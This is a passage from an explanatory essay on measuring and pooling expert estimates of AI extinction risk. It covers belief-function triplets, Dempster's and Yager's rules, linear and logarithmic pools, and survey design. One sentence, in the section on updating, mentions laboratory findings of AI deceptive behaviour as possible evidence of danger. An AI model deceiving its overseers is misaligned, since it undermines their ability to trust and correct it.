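For the die, this gives 1/3, which is correct under his assumption about the hidden sides. Lohn then applies the formula to a Forecasting Research Institute study in which a group concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He says the 25% could come from either of the first two triplets below. He adds that the concerned group might instead have meant the third, in which 25% is their Belief and they know of no evidence against extinction. The last two columns compare his formula with other ways of handling ignorance.

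| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split evenly | Starting from 50%, by Pearl's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 57.1% |

A person with the triplet in the second row has almost no evidence either way, yet the formula gives the same 25% as for someone who claims to have all the evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 49.9% instead.

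The last column uses a conversion from Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), which measures how well the evidence fits each outcome by adding the ignorance to that outcome's certainty. In the second row this gives 0.997 for catastrophe and 0.999 for no catastrophe, so the evidence favours neither. Someone who began at 50% ends at 49.9%, and someone who began at 1% stays at about 1%, which seems right for people who have learned almost nothing.

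Lohn adds that ignorance works like a starting probability of 50%. His formula follows from that starting point if the evidence multiplies the odds by C/N. But then 0.001 for and 0.003 against has the same effect as 0.25 for and 0.75 against. The formula makes more sense if the known evidence is representative of the unknown evidence. For example, if a die has 1,000 sides and you have seen one star and three blanks, you have the triplet in the second row. 25% is a reasonable guess if somebody picked those four sides at random, but our evidence about AI wasn't picked at random.

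The third row is worse, because the formula turns a quarter of certainty and no counter-evidence into a probability of 100%. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero. An even split would also be wrong, because ignorance about extinction is no reason to begin at 50%. An analyst who needs a probability should ask for it directly, as Lohn recommends, and use the triplet only to describe the evidence.

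The formula also affects Lohn's claim that the concerned group and the sceptics could have the same Belief in catastrophe. He gives the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The formula reproduces their answers of 0.1% and 25%, which differ by a factor of 250. With an even split, the same triplets give about 25% and 50%, which differ by a factor of two.

Lohn doesn't think the groups really had equal Beliefs. He expects the concerned group to have a higher C, because it was impressed by cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics to have a higher N, because they thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. But he is right that the two percentages don't show whether people disagree about the case for catastrophe, the case against it or how much they don't know.

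### Two witnesses and two experts

To explain how to combine evidence, Lohn uses two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness tells us nothing, so the 20% chance that Mrs Peacock is unreliable counts as ignorance, not as evidence that Mustard is innocent.

If only one person did it, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Multiplying the figures as if they were independent gives four cases:

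- Only Mrs Peacock is reliable: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- Only Miss Scarlett is reliable: 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%
- Neither is reliable: 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%
- Both are reliable, which is impossible: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The 60% is called the conflict. Dempster's rule throws it away and scales up the other cases so that they total 100%, which gives a Belief of 50% in Mustard's guilt and 37.5% in Plum's. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the Beliefs stay at 20% and 15%, and ignorance rises to 65%.

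Lohn then considers two imaginary AI experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, the combined Belief is the chance that at least one expert's evidence holds, 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. The experts' evidence does not conflict, so the two rules give the same result.

If the experts are instead certain that no catastrophe will occur in those remaining cases, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule leaves Belief at 0.03, while Dempster's rule divides it by 0.71, the total weight of agreement, giving 0.042. Lohn also tries a compromise that treats each expert as only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

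| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Rule | Combined triplet | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster's | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | 0.58 |
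| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager's | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] | 0.59 |

So the same two answers, 15% and 20%, can lead to a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. The gap grows with the number of experts. If ten experts all say 15% and the remaining 85% is ignorance, their combined Belief is about 80%. If the remaining 85% is certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives about 3 in 100 million. This is a strong reason to ask Lohn's second question, since an analyst who hasn't asked it has to guess which case applies.

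There is also reason to distrust both rules for AI experts, because the rules assume that each expert brings independent evidence, and people who study AI risk have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives a result close to an average. Dempster's rule is disputed even when the evidence is independent. *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* (Walley, 1987) found that it is not generally suitable for combining independent observations.

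Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem gives the same 4.2% as Dempster's rule when the experts have no ignorance, but this holds only if both experts would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. Suppose instead that both started at 10%, and separate findings raised one's estimate to 15% and the other's to 20%. Each finding is evidence for catastrophe, so together they should raise the probability further, to about 28%.

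### Do distributions assume too much?

Lohn accepts that a probability distribution improves on a single number. But he objects that distributions impose "structure that is rarely justified", either because the analyst assumes a particular curve or because the weights on all the outcomes must sum to one.

The complaint about curves applies well to SaferAI's method, where two reasonable ways of fitting a curve to the same expert's answers gave means of 12% and 18%. It applies much less to a histogram, because B filled in four bands directly and an analyst has to assume only where the credence lies inside each band.

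B's weights have to sum to one, as do the three numbers in Lohn's triplet, but the triplet lets a respondent leave part of the total uncommitted by calling it ignorance. A histogram could allow the same thing with an extra box for credence that the respondent can't assign to any band. Suppose B puts 40% in that box and divides the other 60% among the bands in the same proportions as before. B's mean is then somewhere between 8.6%, if all the unassigned credence belongs at a probability of zero, and 48.6%, if it all belongs at 100%. An analyst who ignored the box and scaled the bands back up, as Lohn's formula does with ignorance, would get 14.3% again.

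Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, offers a different reason to reject weights that sum to one. He argues that an extended version of Dempster–Shafer theory can express the fear of events a person can't imagine, while probability theory is limited to possibilities the person has thought of. This matters for a list of scenarios, such as the five named routes to catastrophe in the August 2020 questionnaire. It matters less for a question about extinction in general, because the question already includes extinction from unimagined causes. Bands that run from 0 to 100% also cover every possible probability.

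### Can people answer the two questions?

People may already talk the way Lohn wants. Pearl notes that someone who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident in B, even though a 20% probability would mean that B is probably false. Experts who say "10%" about extinction may likewise be reporting how strong they think the case for it is. Hinton might be one of them, since he said he was trying to convey that something very serious could happen.

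Still, many respondents will read "how certain are you that it will occur?" as asking how likely it is. They will answer 20%, then answer 80% when asked how certain they are that it will not occur, and the analyst will record zero ignorance for people who may be quite ignorant. Lohn presumes that the superforecasters, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, were much less certain than that figure suggests, but nobody asked them how certain they were.

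Lohn prefers to ask how strong the evidence is for and against. This avoids the confusion with likelihood, but an expert might sensibly call the evidence for catastrophe 70% strong and the evidence against it 60% strong, and the numbers in a triplet can't add up to more than 100%. You can count the sides of the die, but there is no agreed way to measure a sixth of the evidence about AI. Lohn also suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert has, which is hard to know without knowing what is missing.

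Before asking about AI, survey designers could at least test the wording with Lohn's die by checking how many respondents answer 1/6 and 2/6 to the two questions.

### Limits and older criticism

Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule suits every case and that some produce paradoxes. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has a brain tumour and 1% certain of meningitis, while a second is 99% certain of concussion and 1% certain of meningitis. Meningitis is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance. Dempster's rule could produce the same absurd result in a survey that asked experts to choose between kinds of AI catastrophe.

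Lohn also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be equally sceptical of both. Belief and Plausibility might be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it's easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert claims. Testing this would require many catastrophes, which Lohn hopes will never happen. He says he mostly wants the change to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to improve accuracy.

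Nobody seems to have published a response to the brief by early October 2026, so the most relevant criticism is Pearl's, which is 36 years old. Lohn describes Pearl as a frequent critic who nevertheless agrees that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl says the available methods for turning this evidence into decisions can't use that richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods rival them. Lohn also interprets the gap between Plausibility and Belief as a measure of ignorance, which Pearl denies.

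In Pearl's example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. The jailer names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 3 is guilty, the jailer had to name prisoner 2, but if prisoner 1 is guilty, he could have named either of the others, and we don't know how he chooses. Depending on how he does, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at exactly 1/2, which leaves no gap between them to reflect our ignorance of how the jailer chooses.

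Belief in prisoner 1's guilt would also have risen from 1/3 to 1/2 if the jailer had named prisoner 3. A person who acted on Belief would therefore change their mind whatever the jailer said, and might pay for an answer that couldn't help. An official who used Belief to decide which AI research to fund could make the same mistake.

These objections apply to the arithmetic of updating and combining, not to Lohn's two questions. A survey could ask both questions and simply publish each person's answers beside their probability.

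The published numbers would need careful labels. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate stronger policy. But a Plausibility of 99.7% in the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] means only that there is hardly any evidence against catastrophe. The same triplet gives the absence of catastrophe a Plausibility of 99.9%, so a minister who sees the first figure should also see the second.

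## Combining and comparing people's spreads

If respondents report their evidence in Lohn's way, an analyst needs special rules, such as Dempster's, to combine their answers. If they fill in histograms instead, the analyst can combine the weights directly, but still has to choose a method. Suppose two more invented people, A and E, answer the same questionnaire as B. A is a sceptic who puts no weight on "over 50%", and E is very worried. The means use the same midpoints as before (0.5%, 5%, 30% and 75%).

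| | Under 1% | 1 to 10% | 10 to 50% | Over 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 3.1% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 14.3% |
| E | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 42.8% |
| Linear pool | 28.3% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 15.0% | 20.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 25.1% | 46.7% | 28.3% | 0% | 10.9% |

The linear pool is the average of each column. For "10 to 50%", that is (5 + 25 + 40) / 3 = 23.3%. For the logarithmic pool, the analyst multiplies the three credences in each column and takes the cube root. For the same band, the cube root of 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.40 is 0.171. The four cube roots add up to 0.605, so the analyst divides each by 0.605 to make the total 100%.

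The mean of a linear pool always equals the average of the respondents' means, so anyone who wants only that figure doesn't need the histograms. A pollster might prefer the median of the three means, which is B's 14.3% and wouldn't change even if E's mean rose to 90%. The "combined probability" for the same three people can therefore be 10.9%, 14.3% or 20.1%, depending on the method.

Linear and logarithmic pools also differ in shape. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, wants a combined chart to avoid suggesting a consensus that doesn't exist. When he averages six imaginary experts' spreads over a probability, the result keeps several peaks, although the spreads of two experts with the same median blur together. But the peaks can mislead anyone who wants to know the truth rather than what people think. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people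 who start with no view about how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Their linear pool has two peaks, though the 200 tosses together suggest a roughly fair coin. Their logarithmic pool has a single peak at 50%.

### One zero removes a band

E puts 40% on "over 50%", but the logarithmic pool gives that range 0% because A's zero makes the whole product zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and describes it as protection for members of a group who detest an outcome. A survey respondent who leaves a box empty may just have rounded down, and probably doesn't mean to veto anything. Giving A less weight doesn't help, since any weight above zero still makes the product zero.

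With logarithmic pooling, one person could decide the result of a large survey. If one respondent out of 1,000 put 100% on "under 1%", the pool would also put 100% there, provided the other 999 all gave that band some credence. If any of them gave it 0%, every band would have a 0% from someone, and the pool would be undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore defines the rule only for people who give every possibility some credence.

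The usual fix is to replace zeros with a small number, as Bates did. Here is what happens if the analyst takes that number from A's credence on "under 1%":

| A's credence on "over 50%" | Mean of the logarithmic pool | Mean of the linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9% | 20.1% |
| 0.01% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| 0.1% | 13.7% | 20.1% |
| 1% | 16.6% | 20.3% |

The analyst's choice between 0.01% and 1% changes the logarithmic result by more than four percentage points, though A might not care about the difference. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* (Paaß, 1990) suggests a similar fix for another method of combining experts' judgments, which also fails if the analyst treats some answers as impossible. It would be better to ask A. The questionnaire could show a message such as "You have put 0% on this range. Do you mean that it is impossible?" and let people enter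 fractions of a percent.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose a new finding about AI appears after a survey team publishes its pooled spread. Readers could update the published pool, or the team could ask each respondent to update and then pool the new answers. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both methods give the same result. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit Madansky with introducing the term in 1964.

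Say the finding is four times as probable if the right figure for extinction is above 10% as it is if the right figure is below 10%. These are the resulting means:

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 19.7% | 19.7% |

The logarithmic pool passes the test because the analyst multiplies by the same factor of four before or after pooling. The linear pool fails because updating it shifts weight towards the people who expected the finding. E had put 80% on the bands that made the finding likely, while A had put 5% on them. Pooling linearly and then updating gives the same result as updating each person's spread and then weighting A at 18%, B at 29% and E at 53%.

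That shift may be reasonable. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a particular horse won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When they learn from a newspaper that the horse did win, Daniel has the better record, so it seems natural to give him more weight in predicting today's race. An externally Bayesian rule with fixed weights can't make that adjustment.

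Dietrich and List, however, point out that anyone who controls when information comes out can manipulate a rule that fails the test. In the example, a company with an alarming finding could change the pooled figure by more than seven points just by choosing whether to release it before or after the survey.

The test also assumes that everyone agrees on how strongly the evidence favours each band. Genest states this condition in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, but it often won't hold for AI. E may see deceptive behaviour in a laboratory as strong evidence of danger, while A thinks it shows very little. If A doesn't update at all, neither column of the table describes what the group would believe after the finding.

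### Shared and private evidence

The right rule for combining opinions depends largely on where they came from. For a yes-or-no event, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the logarithmic pool as the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's evidence. If two people started at even odds, an answer of 0.1% implies much stronger evidence than an answer of 50%. The logarithmic pool of the two answers is therefore only about 3%, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates, while their ordinary average is about 25%.

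Averaging people's evidence makes sense if they have all read the same papers and differ only in how they interpret them, but it discards much of the evidence if each person has separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that when two people pool their spreads over a coin's bias logarithmically, the result is the same as updating on half of their combined tosses. With 50 people, it is the same as using a fiftieth of the tosses.

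For separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the credences without taking a root. In their example, every member of a climate panel is 90% sure of something because of private information, so the panel as a whole should be more than 90% sure. The same reasoning has a surprising effect on spreads. Suppose three people all began with 25% on each band, and three independent pieces of evidence led each of them to B's spread. Their combined spread is then:

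| | Under 1% | 1 to 10% | 10 to 50% | Over 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence (logarithmic pool) | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Separate evidence (multiplied) | 0.4% | 92.8% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 6.7% |

All three respondents gave identical answers, but if their evidence was separate, the combined probability of extinction is less than half what it would be if they shared the same evidence. An analyst can't tell from the histograms whether the evidence was shared, so the questionnaire should ask what people based their answers on.

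Multiplying people's spreads can count the same evidence twice when they have already heard each other's views. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who each toss a coin once, pool by multiplying, then toss and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees two tails. The final result counts the first round twice, as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four. Multiplying the experts' revised answers in a Delphi study like the one by Saeri and colleagues could similarly count their early opinions again.

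AI experts share only part of their evidence, because they all have the published research but some also know unpublished results from their own companies. Dietrich and List say that such cases need more complicated rules. When people share most of their evidence, the logarithmic pool is easier to defend than multiplication, provided nobody has given any range zero credence.

Dietrich and List defend the linear pool as a fair way to represent what people think, not as a way to find the truth, so it is the natural choice for a news report on a survey. It can also give the right estimate, as with the two experts in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. If exactly one of A, B and E has the spread that the evidence supports, the linear pool's 20.1% is the correct probability for someone who can't tell which one.

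### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement?

The spread of a linear pool has two sources. People disagree, and each of them is unsure. An analyst can separate the two with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance of the pool = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's means

A's own variance is 42 squared percentage points, B's is 317 and E's is 784, for an average of 381. The variance of their three means is 279. The pooled distribution therefore has a variance of 660, 58% of which comes from individuals' own uncertainty. If a survey asked for single numbers and everyone gave their mean, it would measure only the variance of 279 between people.

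This calculation also distinguishes the two groups of 100 people from the discussion of single-number surveys. In one group, half the people were sure of 1% and half were sure of 19%. In the other, each person put half their credence on 1% and half on 19%. Both groups have the same linear pool, with a variance of 81, but the variance is entirely between people in the first group and entirely within people in the second.

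The 58% is a little too low because it treats each band as a single point. If people spread their credence evenly inside each band, the share of uncertainty within people would be about 61%. The share also depends on the scale. Variance in percentage points weights the upper bands very heavily, so E alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the uncertainty within people. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.5% to 5% counts as much as going from 5% to 50%, the share falls to 48%. Reporting that most of the uncertainty is within people would therefore be misleading if the claim rested on only one scale.

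### Real disagreement and overlapping doubt

The variance describes a whole group, but an analyst can compare two people by taking the smaller of their credences in each band and adding these up. A and B share 10% on "under 1%", 25% on "1 to 10%", 5% on "10 to 50%" and nothing above that, so their shared weight is 40%. Identical spreads would give 100%. The last column of the table shows the average distance credence has to move to turn one person's spread into the other's.

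| | Gap between means | Shared weight | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11.2 points | 40% | 0.9 bands |
| B and E | 28.5 points | 50% | 0.9 bands |
| A and E | 39.7 points | 25% | 1.8 bands |

B's mean is much closer to A's than to E's. But B's spread overlaps more with E's, because both take "10 to 50%" seriously. B and E might mainly debate how much credence to move from one band to the next, whereas A and E would have to argue about whether a high probability is believable at all.

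Two people can have the same mean but no shared weight, as with C, who was sure of 10%, and D, who was split between 1% and 19%. Two people who both have D's spread share all their weight, so reporting a disagreement because one wrote 1% on a form and the other wrote 19% would be a mistake. The clearest sign of real disagreement is a low shared weight between two narrow spreads. If both spreads are wide and mostly overlap, the respondents may disagree very little, even when their best guesses differ.

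Shared weight ignores the distance between bands. A person certain of "under 1%" has a shared weight of zero with someone certain of "1 to 10%" and with someone certain of "over 50%". The average move distinguishes these cases, because it is one band in the first and three in the second. Wide bands can also hide disagreement. If one person is sure of 11% and another is sure of 49%, both answers fall in the same band, so their shared weight is 100%.

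People's spreads may be worth pooling even when they overlap little. Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss computer simulations by Igor Douven in which agents estimate a coin's bias. Each agent tosses the coin privately, then pools only with agents whose spreads are close enough to its own. When Pettigrew and Weisberg reran these simulations with 50 agents, the most accurate groups were those whose members pooled even with agents whose spreads were very different. However, these agents all tossed the same coin and started from the same beliefs, which makes their differences more useful than those between people with rival theories of AI.

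### Changing the bands and midpoints

The means of A, B and E depend on the number chosen to represent each band. Geometric midpoints would be an equally reasonable choice, as they suit a scale where the top of each band is several times the bottom. The geometric midpoint of "1 to 10%" is the square root of 1 × 10, or 3.2%, and those of the next two bands are 22.4% and 70.7%. The bottom band has no geometric midpoint because it starts at zero, so the analyst has to choose a figure such as 0.1%.

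| | Earlier midpoints | Geometric midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| B | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| E | 42.8% | 37.7% |
| Linear pool | 20.1% | 16.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 10.9% | 7.8% |

Every figure is lower, although no respondent has changed their mind. An analyst could publish both columns, or ask each respondent for a typical value within the band where they put the most credence.

Moving the band edges affects the logarithmic pool more deeply. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which two people both put 50% on "no rain". One puts 17% on heavy rain and 33% on light rain, and the other does the reverse. The logarithmic pool puts 52% on "no rain", but merging the two kinds of rain into one option changes that to 50%.

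The effect is larger for A, B and E. Merging their top two bands into "over 10%" also removes A's zero:

| Pooled credence on "over 10%" | Separate top bands | Merged top band |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 28.3% | 34.5% |

So the choice of bands can change a logarithmic pool even when nobody's answers change. This can't happen with a linear pool, though the bands may still influence the answers people give. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can be both externally Bayesian and consistent when options merge, unless it adopts one person's view. The paper adds that some statisticians don't find this worrying, because a group's pooled opinion needn't behave like one person's.

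### Giving some people more weight

Equal weights can count the same evidence more than once. If five of E's colleagues also answered the survey and gave exactly E's spread, because they all rely on the same internal research, the mean of the linear pool would rise from 20% to 34% without any new evidence. An analyst could avoid this by asking for respondents' employers and main sources, then giving each cluster a single share of the weight. Choosing the clusters would still take judgement, since colleagues sometimes think independently and people who don't know each other often rely on the same sources.

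Weights can also reflect forecasting skill. The linear mean is 15.8% if A has half the weight and the others a quarter each, and 25.7% if E has half instead. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so the weights would have to be based on forecasts of AI progress or smaller accidents, and someone good at predicting benchmark scores may know little about how governments would handle a dangerous system.

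In a linear pool, each person needs one weight for their whole spread. Dietrich and List explain that if the weights vary by band, for example to trust a sceptic more on the low bands and a safety researcher more on the high ones, the combined credences may no longer add up to 100%.

There is also little evidence on whether to recruit better forecasters or more of them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compares using five very good people at $200 an hour with using 200 anonymous internet users who work for almost nothing, and reports never having seen good data on the choice.

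### Marks and ranges without weights

None of these calculations works on Bensinger's chart, because its marks aren't weights, but an analyst can count the marks. If 60 out of 100 people accept "around 10%" as a reasonable answer, that 60% measures the group's tolerance of the view, not its credence in it.

Ranges can be combined without adding weights. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a rule that gives a person at 20% and a person at 40% the joint opinion "20 to 40%". For the means of A, B and E, the rule gives 3.1 to 42.8%. The group could then agree to a safety measure that is worthwhile even at 3.1%, and reject one that isn't worthwhile even at 42.8%. The range doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure that becomes worthwhile somewhere between those figures, and one extreme respondent can make it almost useless by stretching it to cover 0 to 100%.

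### Which rules forecast better?

Researchers have tested pooling rules mainly on single probabilities for events whose outcomes were soon known. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reports that linear pooling is the most common rule in fields such as meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis. It often beats more sophisticated rules, which tend to overfit by matching chance patterns in past data.

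Other results favour the geometric mean of odds. On 330 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a slightly better Brier score, at 0.090, than the median (0.091) or the ordinary average (0.094); lower is better. *Aggregating forecasts*, a LessWrong post, discusses a study by Satopää and colleagues in which an extra step mattered more. They raised the geometric mean of the odds to a power, which pushes the result away from 50%. This makes sense if forecasters have partly separate evidence, for the same reason that the climate panel should be more than 90% sure. The best power was between 1.161 and 3.921.

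Analysts should know how much evidence the respondents share before they raise the pooled odds to a power in a survey on extinction. The geometric mean of odds for the means of A, B and E gives a probability of 13.7%. Raising those odds to a power of 1.161 lowers the probability to 10.5%, and a power of 3.921 lowers it to 0.07%.

These tests also can't show which way of pooling whole spreads is best, because the outcome of a one-off event can only test a spread's mean. To compare pooling methods, designers could randomly pick one of the bags of red balls suggested earlier, let several people draw balls from it, and collect each person's spread over the share of red balls. They could then check which method puts the most credence on the band containing the true share. They would need to run this once with everyone seeing the same draws and once with each person seeing different ones, because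 the best method probably differs between the two cases.
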